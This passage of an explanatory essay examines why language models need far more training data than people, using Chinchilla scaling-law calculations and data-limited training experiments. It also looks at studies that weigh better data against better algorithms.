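People may also need less data because the brain is larger than any language model. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 5 trillion weights in the leading models, and concludes that models 10 to 100 times larger still could not learn as efficiently as people. Patel also concludes that even an infinitely large model would need only about 10 times less data. Patel bases this argument on a scaling law, a fitted formula that estimates a model's prediction error from its size and amount of training data.

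The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind, led by Jordan Hoffmann, that produced a model called Chinchilla. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs.

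The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the network 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less data. The change lowers the second term by about α% of its value and raises the third by about β% of its value. At the best balance the two effects cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

A model that meets this condition is compute-optimal. Its size term equals β/α times its data term, so the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the network grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the amount of data can fall to D′, where the data term alone equals the old total:

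B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is a factor of 8.5, but those constants contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit, with α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, which is the ratio Chinchilla used, while the original constants give about 70. With the corrected constants, the saving is a factor of 7.1. Patel's figure of about 10 is close enough for the argument.

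A finite increase in size saves less data. If a compute-optimal model grew 20-fold, from 5 trillion weights to 100 trillion, it could reach the same loss with a fifth to a quarter of the data under either set of constants.

Patel's result applies only to models that start out compute-optimal, and many do not. Developers often train a small network on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small network is cheaper to run afterwards. Its size term is then large compared with its data term, so there is more to gain from a bigger network. Take a model with a tenth of the optimal number of weights and ten times the optimal number of tokens. It uses the same computation but has 100 times the optimal ratio of tokens to weights. The saving becomes:

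D/D′ = (1 + (β/α) × 10^(α+β))^(1/β)

This is about 204 with the original constants and 163 with the corrected ones. For example, by the corrected formula, an infinitely large network would need about 91 billion tokens to match the loss of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 16 trillion tokens. That is still more than 300 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

The formula therefore sets no fixed ceiling on the saving. But a 100,000-fold saving, roughly the gap in exposure, would require a starting model trained at about 110,000 times the optimal ratio of tokens to weights, or roughly two million tokens per weight. For realistic starting models, increasing size alone would save far less than that.

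### How far to trust the formula

The equation treats the effects of size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they are not. In their analysis, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest, and the Chinchilla formula was least accurate for very large networks with little data and very small networks with a lot. They raised the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power k:

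L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On their own set of training runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7%.

The new formula makes size look less helpful because its fitted constants differ. The expression for the data saving stays the same, since raising the sum to a power doesn't change the best balance. The table applies this expression to the paper's fits for two sets of training runs, its own and a public one called Farseer.

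| Fit | α | β | Saving from a compute-optimal start | Saving from 100 times the optimal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla constants | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times | 204 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times | 163 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times | 161 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times | 123 times |

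Videau and colleagues fitted the older formula to the same two sets of runs and found that it implied 14-fold and 8-fold savings from a compute-optimal start. Allowing size and data to interact therefore reduces the estimate by about half in one case and two thirds in the other.

Patel says different constants would not change the nature of the result. That is true for the constants researchers have measured, but not for all possible constants. If α and β are equal, the saving is 2^(1/β), which would reach 100,000 if both were about 0.06, but the smallest exponent in any of these fits is 0.24.

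Extrapolation is a more serious problem, because an infinite network is far beyond the data and fits disagree widely even much closer to it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard method. At 300 times the largest training budget in the data, the alternatives differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computation they predicted would be needed to reach the same loss. Some of this disagreement arose because the standard method failed to find the best fit. Yet even on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one differed by a factor of 75.

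*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method and results under various changes and found that the advice on balancing size and data held up. This supports the balance condition in the derivation, but a formula can work well for dividing a training budget and still fail for an enormous network with very little text.

The brain would be such a network. If each synapse counts as one weight, a person has about two millionths of a word per weight. Adding 100 billion tokens of sensory experience, the middle of Patel's range, raises the ratio to only a thousandth of a token per weight. In the Chinchilla data, the five runs with the least text for their size had fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight. Their loss was up to 70% higher than that of models with similar budgets, and the reason is unknown. Besiroglu and colleagues left these runs out of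 their main fit. Including them changes the saving only slightly, to about 6.4, but makes the constants of the data term far less certain.

The formula also describes only one family of networks, trained in one way, with a single pass over ordinary text. A developer with little data could train on it repeatedly or generate more. Even within this family, the formula's constants depend on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work at DeepSeek in which better data reduced the number of tokens needed per weight. The language people hear and read may also be better data than web text.

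The calculation also can't show how much data a larger network would need to reach human competence, because it predicts loss, and two learners with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 3.5 for an infinitely large network trained once on a person's 210 million words. A network with only 80 million weights could match that after 2 billion tokens, but it would be far less capable than an educated adult. The adult might not have a low loss either, since language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years.

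### The brain as a very large network trained on little data

Some people think the brain's size matters more than the formula implies. A developer with limited computation has to divide it between weights and data. Evolution faced a different limit, because the length of childhood restricts how much experience a brain can get, while a larger brain mainly needs more food. A learner with many connections and little experience might therefore work best with methods that AI companies have had little reason to develop.

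Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that the brain is an extremely overparameterised network, with far more adjustable connections than it needs to fit its experience, and that it learns in very large steps from a small, varied and carefully filtered set of data. In some experiments with artificial networks, the error on new examples rises as the network becomes just large enough to memorise its training data, then falls again as the network grows further. In others, a network memorises its examples first and learns the general rule only after much more training. Gwern proposes that large steps could carry a huge network quickly to such a general solution, which the essay calls catapulting. The learner would perform badly until late in training and remember few details, which resembles humans' slow childhood and unreliable memory.

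Gwern rates the proposal as unlikely to be correct. It doesn't conflict with the scaling-law calculation, because it concerns a different training method, to which the fitted constants wouldn't apply. The proposal and Patel's view both place people on a different scaling curve from current models, but they differ on whether a much larger network is part of the reason.

Counting synapses can't settle this, because nobody knows how many weights correspond to one synapse. A single nerve cell can behave like a small network with several layers, so the count may be too low, but much of the cell's chemistry may contribute nothing to learning. The estimate also depends on which brain regions it includes. The two areas of the cortex most closely associated with language have perhaps 400 million to 700 million nerve cells. At a thousand weights per cell, that is 400 billion to 700 billion weights,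 fewer than Patel's estimate for the leading models. By that count, a person learns language from far less text than the models do without having a larger network, unless language learning also relies heavily on the rest of the brain.

The brain also differs from current models in ways other than size. For example, people keep learning as they act, while a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. Comparing sizes can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size, but researchers could test part of the idea directly. Gwern suggests training networks with several trillion weights for relatively few steps, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, and then testing them on arithmetic, small images and examples designed to fool them.

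## Experiments that train models on limited data

To explain the gap, Frank advised holding the data constant and varying the learner. Developers long had little reason to do this, because text was plentiful and computation was the main cost. But computation is now growing much faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put the growth at about fourfold a year for pretraining computation and about 3% a year for web text. Several groups now fix the amount of text and test how much more a network can learn from it.

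### Training on a child's supply of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has asked entrants to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. The 2026 edition limits its two standard tracks to 10 million and 100 million words and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The larger limit is slightly above the organisers' highest estimate of how many words a child has heard by age 12. Entrants may go through the text up to ten times, with no limit on computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026).

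*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that some winners of the first challenge scored higher on its tests than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, despite using less than 0.01% as much data. This suggests that a good method can replace most of the data needed to learn grammar, which the tests emphasize and every page of text illustrates. Rarer knowledge is much harder to learn from so few words. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. It chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time, close to the roughly 89% that individual people manage. On a test of basic knowledge about objects, space and social life, it scored about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

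Researchers tested two of the stronger entries on sentences such as "I know what she ate", where "what" stands for the missing object of "ate". The models had learned this grammatical pattern only partly and often failed to extend it to other constructions.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) summarised the third challenge, the latest with published results. Many entrants tried a curriculum, which presents text in a planned order, often from easy to hard. Changes to the network or its prediction task worked better. The winners included a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with many words hidden, and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks chose which words to hide based on how well the model could already predict them.

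Another winner learned through interaction. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes that track as one in which a small model learns from a larger one. Some of what the small model learns may therefore come from text outside its data limit.

The BabyLM Challenge offers evidence on two explanations of the gap between language models and children, though it doesn't give a single figure for data saved. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. This counts against the idea that adding pictures to current methods is enough to close the gap, but not against the idea that the senses help children learn language. The paper also reports that entries did better the more computation they used, even though all had the same small supply of text.

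### Repeated passes, regularization and ensembles

Kim and colleagues measured how efficiently models can learn from limited data when computation is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about as many as the words Patel assumes a person takes in by age 18. Their baseline already repeated the text and used the best network size they could find. It stopped improving because the network began to memorise the text, so its loss on new text rose with too many passes or too many weights.

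The researchers used much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that the network keeps mainly the patterns the text reinforces often. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. They also built an ensemble by training several networks from different random starts and averaging their predictions. Each network picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text.

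They then calculated that the baseline would need 3.75 times as much text to reach the same loss as an ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion weights each. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many networks of infinite size. Each network in the five-network ensemble was 140 times the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens. If each made 16 passes over the text, as the paper's rule for ensembles implies, the five together used about 11,000 times the computation of a compute-optimal network trained on the text once.

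Running the resulting model need not take so much compute. The researchers had an ensemble of eight smaller networks generate text, then trained a single network of the same small size on a mixture of that text and the original text. The single network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Another of their experiments is closer to Patel's main concern, the data needed to add a skill to a trained model. They trained a model with 3 billion weights further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and compared it with the same model trained on 73 billion. An ensemble of eight models trained on the smaller amount averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for the model trained on more. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. That is probably an overestimate, because the run on 73 billion tokens kept its original training settings. On 4 billion tokens, replacing those settings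 with smaller batches and repeated passes raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%. Better tuning would probably have raised the score on 73 billion tokens too.

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public competition run by the research company Q Labs, gives everyone 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on new text wins. The opening entry, in February 2026, had a loss of 3.402 after 47 minutes on a machine with eight graphics chips. By late April, the record in the unlimited track was 3.001, which means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token had risen from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 20. The record run took 68 hours on four such machines, about 350 times the computation of the opening entry.

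About half of this improvement needed almost no extra computation. In the track with a one-hour limit, contestants lowered the loss to 3.195 through small changes, such as reshuffling documents between passes, averaging the weights from different points in training, and running the middle layers several times. These gains suggest that ordinary training methods waste some of their data because nobody had tuned them for limited data.

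*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) went further with the same 100 million tokens. The method raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles and saves a copy of the network after each cycle. Each new copy also learns to match the probabilities its predecessor gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone. The method then uses a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the final average. With 960 passes over the data in total, it reached a loss that a plain recipe would need 12.9 times as much data to match.

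Most of that factor came from older ideas. After 256 passes, an ordinary ensemble of eight networks reached a factor of about 10, and the new method reached about 12. Using nearly four times as many passes raised the new method's factor by less than one. The full ensemble also takes a lot of computation to use, since every copy has to process each piece of text.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) shows why such methods may be hard to apply to the largest models. A training program averages over a batch of text before each change to the weights. Smaller batches make these changes noisier, which seems to hinder memorisation. For a network with 1.5 billion weights and a billion tokens of text, cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 increased the number of useful passes over the text from 8 to 20. Dividing the documents into new sequences on each pass, along with changing how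 the network stores its vocabulary, increased it to 32. But smaller batches require more steps, which must run one after another, so extra chips can shorten training only so far. Min extrapolates that training a network with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take more than 20 years.

### Filtering hard or keeping everything

Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect. Training repeatedly on what is left trades variety for quality. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this tradeoff on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. They compared the whole sample with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it, training on each until more training stopped helping.

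With little computation, training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With networks of 330 million weights or more and enough passes over the data, it gave lower loss than training on any of the five filtered versions, even though the researchers measured loss on cleaner text, including educational pages. A network with 15 million weights showed no sign that it would ever do better with the unfiltered text. The heaviest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of that quality and found that the full sample still gave lower loss.

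They also deliberately added junk to the training data. Large networks mostly learned to ignore strings of random letters. Documents with their words in random order helped, presumably because related words still appeared in the same document.

Other results favour filtering, and differences in computation explain most of the disagreement. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trained German models with 350 million weights on 100 billion tokens in total. A strictly filtered selection, repeated 3.6 times, gave 14.4% correct answers after further tuning, compared with 9.1% for a single pass over random text. Another selection, repeated 4.8 times, gave only 9.6%, so repetition did not help without a good filter. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) also used repetition, with four passes over 570 billion filtered tokens.

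How the repeats are spread also matters. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that repeating only part of the training data does the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their entire Common Crawl collection, 240 trillion tokens, would start to give better results than training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. For now, filtering saves computation, but it discards text that a larger network trained for longer could have learned from. This is a reason to doubt that cleaner data is always better.

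### Getting more from text by writing or pretraining on something else

A network trained in the usual way learns how words within a document depend on one another, but gets little help in seeing how separate documents are related. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, used those relations to produce more text:

1. They searched the training collection for pairs of related documents.
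2. They trained a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. They had this model write a large number of new documents, and trained a fresh network on these together with the originals.

The networks had 3 billion weights and trained on up to a trillion tokens, counting repeats. The baseline used the same amount of computation but only repeated the original documents. A third network had 20 times as much unique text. The synthetic documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement that the extra real text gave.

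If performance rises by the same amount each time the unique text doubles, 60% of the gain from a 20-fold increase is equivalent to about a sixfold increase in text, since 20^0.6 is about 6, rather than to 60% of the data. With faster diminishing returns, it would be nearer fourfold. The method added no new human writing and the baseline already used repetition, so the gain must come from patterns that were already in the collection.

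Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on data with no language in it, generated by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. They generated many automata with different random rules and trained the network to predict how the grids would change. To predict well, the network has to infer each rule from the states it has already seen, so the task trains in-context learning. After training on about 164 million tokens of this data, the network reached the same loss in ordinary text pretraining about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than it would have without this first stage.

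The gain is small but theoretically interesting, because the grids can't have taught the network any English or any facts. The network learned something more like a prior, a tendency to infer rules from context. A short program can generate the grids, so the result fits Marblestone's suggestion that a small genome could specify a useful curriculum, but the effect is far too small to show that the brain works this way.

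### Practice inside a learned world

Outside language, the largest reductions in training data come from programs that learn to predict their surroundings and then practise on those predictions. EfficientZero V2, which plays Atari games after two hours of experience, turns each screen into a compact description. One part of the program predicts how each possible action will change that description and what reward will follow. Other parts suggest good moves and estimate the score still to come. Before each move, the program searches through simulated moves, then trains itself to choose the one the search found best.

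Dreamer 4, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, trained to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded play to predict how the screen responds to the mouse and keyboard, then practised using reinforcement learning inside those predictions. When tested in the real game, it sometimes found a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 actions in sequence, but it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. New players need far less than 2,500 hours to find their first diamond, so Dreamer 4 is less sample-efficient than a person.

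Language models haven't achieved comparable savings in data, partly because much of what they have to learn consists of facts. Two hours of play can reveal most of an Atari game's few fixed rules and how it is scored, but imagined practice can't teach a language model the boiling point of a compound it has never read about. Planning also tends to exploit errors in a learned model. In a game, the next real screen exposes these errors, but a language model that practices legal advice against its own simulation of a judge may only become more confident in its mistakes. Where reliable feedback exists, as in programming and mathematics, developers can easily run the real check and have less use for an imagined one.

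The nearest equivalents in language are probably methods that train a network on text or probabilities that an earlier network produced. They save data, but only by single-digit or low double-digit factors.

### Small networks trained on a thousand puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) also provides little training data, with only about a thousand public puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid.

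Some very small networks do surprisingly well with these alone. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the developer mvakde, describes a network that trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and solved 44% of the public test puzzles in the first version of the benchmark. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu (2026) treated the grids as pictures and reached 60.4% with a standard image network, close to the average person's score. The leading language models have since passed these scores, but they were trained on trillions of tokens.

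The networks are trained on few puzzles, but many times on each. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), one well-known small model takes about 750,000 training steps with 768 examples in each. That is about 576 million examples, or more than half a million per puzzle. Most are altered copies, with different colours or a rotated grid. The copies work because recolouring or rotating a grid usually leaves the puzzle's logic intact, which is prior knowledge supplied by the developer.

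Much of the learning also happens on the test puzzle itself, because many of these systems adjust their weights on its example pairs before answering. In *arc tiny transformer models*, a network with 50 million weights solved 9% of the puzzles with one direct guess. After this adjustment, and with 128 altered versions of each puzzle to choose from, it solved 47.75% with two guesses. The retraining counts as learning from a few examples. People solve the puzzles with far less practice, though they bring years of looking at shapes and patterns.

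The network that scored 44% on the first version of ARC scored only 7% on the harder second version. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes a similar drop, from 32% to 2%, for a small network called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also found that the network's brain-inspired hierarchy made little difference, and that much of the gain came from a loop in which the network repeatedly revises its own answer. More varied data helped the 44% network, even though that project was devoted to sample efficiency. An earlier version of the post about it, mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, lists the data first among the changes that raised the score, ahead of a deeper and more modern network.

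### How much of the gap these gains could close

The table sets out the gains that can be expressed as a saving in text.

| Method | Unique text | Baseline | Equivalent increase in data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | Repeated text, best network size | 3.75 times | About 11,000 times a compute-optimal single pass |
| Unlimited size and number of networks (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | Same | 5.17 times, extrapolated | Unlimited |
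| Linked copies of a network (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | Plain recipe | 12.9 times | 960 passes in total |
| Synthetic related documents (Yang and colleagues) | One twentieth of the full collection | Repeated text | Up to about 4 to 6 times, converted from the 60% result | Same training budget as the baseline |
| Cellular automata first (Lee and colleagues) | Ordinary pretraining text | No automata | 1.4 to 1.6 times | About 164 million extra tokens |

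Published training totals for language models are roughly 100,000 times what an ordinary adult takes in. Cutting the data needed by a factor of 12.9 would reduce that ratio to about 7,800. Multiplying the most favourable figures for linked copies, synthetic documents and automata gives a factor of about 120, which would still leave a ratio of around 800.

The combined saving is probably well below 120-fold, because the methods overlap. Strong weight decay, small batches, reshuffled text and ensembles all limit the harm from memorisation, so a network that already uses one of them gains less from adding another. In Min's experiments, changing the weight decay between passes no longer helped once the batch size was optimal, and two of the three networks did best with larger batches again after the other improvements. Synthetic documents and learning from an earlier copy may also extract some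 of the same patterns. The factors also have different baselines, since 12.9 includes the benefit of simple repetition and 5.17 doesn't.

Some of the gains combine. In Kim and colleagues' extrapolations, better weight decay and larger networks together had the same effect as 2.29 times as much data, and adding ensembles raised this to 5.17 times. The *Slowrun* record also improved through many small changes that built on one another. Nobody has tested all the methods together, and automata or synthetic documents might add more to an ensemble than another ensembling technique would.

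The ratio of 100,000 compares unequal learners, but the best data-efficient models can be compared with a child who has encountered a similar amount of language. These models train on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is near the top of the range for a 12-year-old. The strongest ensemble from Mandal and colleagues correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, most of which had four choices. A 12-year-old would probably do much better, helped by lessons and years of handling real objects.

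It is also uncertain how far the gains carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues' curves predict about the same data saving at every scale, but they were fitted to runs with 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Leading developers may already use some of these methods, since distillation, repeated passes over the data and synthetic text are common in published recipes. If so, today's ratio already reflects the data those methods save.

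## Experiments that separate better data from better algorithms

Patel's second claim is about how much past progress came from better learning methods and how much from better text. Experiments with a fixed supply of text can't show this, though they can show what a better method saves. To separate the two contributions, researchers express each improvement as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given result.

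Suppose training a network to answer 40% of test questions correctly takes 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations with an old recipe and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ with a new one. The new recipe has a compute multiplier of 4. A developer who aims for the best balance between weights and tokens reduces both together, so the new run uses about half as many of each, rather than a quarter of the text. As a rule of thumb, the number of tokens falls by a factor equal to the square root of the compute multiplier.

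### Crossing seven recipes with seven collections of text

Patel and J. Han tested the second claim directly in the September 2026 follow-up to Patel's essay. They chose published training recipes and public text collections from the years 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to that of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They differ in network design, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights). The text collections range from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which its developers selected from a far larger crawl using a program trained to predict which pages improve a model.

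Patel and Han trained networks with different combinations of training recipe and text, using compute budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget they tried several network sizes to find the best balance between the number of weights and the number of training tokens. The networks had learned from different text, so their losses weren't comparable. Patel and Han instead compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

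At 10¹⁹ operations, the better text gave a multiplier of 12.0 and the better recipes gave 3.7. Because multipliers compound, it is natural to compare their logarithms, and by that measure data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Patel and Han also scored all 49 combinations of recipe and text collection at a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. They fitted a formula that gives each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points and adds the two. It explained 88% of the variance in the scores, so they concluded that the gains are mostly independent, meaning that better text helps an old recipe about as much as a new one. They ran each combination only once, so the other 12% mixes real interactions between recipe and text with random variation between runs.

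The multipliers look less independent than the scores. If they were independent, improving both the data and the model design would give 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han measured the joint gain at 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. Whichever improvement comes second adds less than it would alone. If both separate multipliers start from the 2019 combination, data gets 92% of the credit when it is improved first and 52% when it is improved second. Data gets at least half the credit either way, but its threefold lead over model design depends on the order.

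### Small networks and easy tests

The experiment's largest compute budget was about 50 million times smaller than that of the largest pretraining runs, going by Mohri and colleagues' estimate. At 20 tokens per weight, it is enough to train a network with about 290 million weights on 5.8 billion tokens. A network that small has little spare capacity, so poor text hurts its performance a lot. Patel and Han expect that better data may matter less for large networks, which fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that filtering stops helping when networks are large enough and train for long enough.

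A run of that size also never uses up its dataset, since even OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens. The experiment therefore measures the quality of each dataset but not the benefit of having more text, even though the growth of datasets is one of the largest changes since 2019.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. Training on The Pile, whose 22 sources include medical papers, patents, court opinions and computer code, gave much worse results than training on OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to such text helping little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of legal or programming knowledge. The multiplier of 12.0 therefore partly reflects how closely the newer collections match these ten benchmarks.

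In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect this. They find that data selection only lets a model reach the same performance with less data when the original training text already matches the target, but can raise the best performance the model can reach when the two differ, as ordinary web pages differ from exam questions. This is close to Patel's description of developers moving their training data towards the tasks they care about.

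However, selecting training data can also improve a model's performance on tasks the data wasn't selected for. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), researchers changed only the pretraining data of models that handle both images and text, keeping the network, training recipe and amount of computation the same. They report large gains, including on tests unlike those they had selected the data for.

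Patel and Han may also have underestimated how much the recipes help. They tuned mainly the learning rate, and they warn that the multipliers for recipes are less certain than their error bars suggest. One newer recipe, NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget, perhaps because the benchmarks are noisy. Patel and Han also think research on models was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible. Much of this research keeps training stable or stops a network from running out of memory as it grows. A technique that prevents a run on 100,000 chips from failing has a multiplier of about 1 on a small network that would never have failed.

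The experiment leaves out the kind of data that Patel's original essay emphasizes, with no expert demonstrations, synthetic text or post-training. Most of its collections are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl. It is good evidence that choosing web text well mattered more than network design for small models, but it doesn't show that companies improved their models by buying examples for one occupation after another.

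It also doesn't measure sample efficiency. By the square-root rule, a multiplier of 12.0 means about 3.5 times fewer training tokens, but developers had to collect and discard a great deal of text to get those tokens. The recipes' multiplier of 3.7 means about 1.9 times fewer tokens. If that were typical, six years of published work on model design would have barely narrowed a gap of a factor of roughly 100,000. But the recipes' designers were trying to save computation, and the experiments on limited data show that they could have saved much more text by using more computation.

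### Improvements that grow with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of around 2 to 22 months. Over the whole period, the computation needed fell by a factor of about 22,000.

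Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where this factor came from. They took a small network with 3.6 million weights and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the individual changes had multipliers below 2. Going from an LSTM, the leading design for text before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer had a multiplier of 7.9 at this scale, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains together. Patel and Han's joint gain was also smaller than the product of its separate gains.

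Small improvements could not add up to 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for improvements that matter more in larger runs. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

C is the training computation, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no network could avoid on this text. The exponent a was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's multiplier is that number divided by C, so it grows as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in computation makes the multiplier about 2.4 times larger, even without new algorithms.

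The second improvement that grows with scale is the move to the Chinchilla balance between weights and tokens. The earlier rule, from a 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan, was to put most additional computation into larger networks and relatively little into more text. This mistake did little harm in small runs but more in larger ones.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated efficiency gains by extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023. The change from LSTMs to Transformers multiplied compute efficiency by 352, the corrected balance between model size and training data by 3.7, and everything else they counted by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, so most of the measured progress came from those changes and from the growth in computation that made them effective.

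The total depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. When the researchers kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations and varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

When improvements grow with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each recipe with one from a few months earlier, in which case their internal figures would include little of this apparent growth.

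### Why loss says little about data

The 3,360-fold total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. In an earlier version of the paper, the total was 6,930 and the shortfall only a factor of 3.2, which some readers took as the most that better data could have contributed in 11 years. Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, rejected this reading in an online discussion, saying that the authors don't claim that data fills the remaining gap, let alone that it explains broader improvements in what models can do. The shortfall could also come from better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

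The larger problem is that both numbers are based on loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured how well models predicted two standard sets of text, one from Wikipedia and one mostly from newspapers. Training a model on carefully selected lessons and explanations may help it answer many more questions correctly without improving its predictions of newspaper text. Better data could therefore have improved useful skills a great deal while hardly changing the 22,000 figure. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the newest had a claimed tenfold advantage.

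Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An analysis based on loss would miss almost all of that improvement, whether it came from the training method or the practice tasks.

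Recent measurements have the same limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses of 13 OpenAI models on code from OpenAI that they had not been trained on. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. This is a sharp acceleration in pretraining, but we can't tell from the trend alone whether it came from more computation, better text or better design. More training on code, for example, would lower the loss on code.

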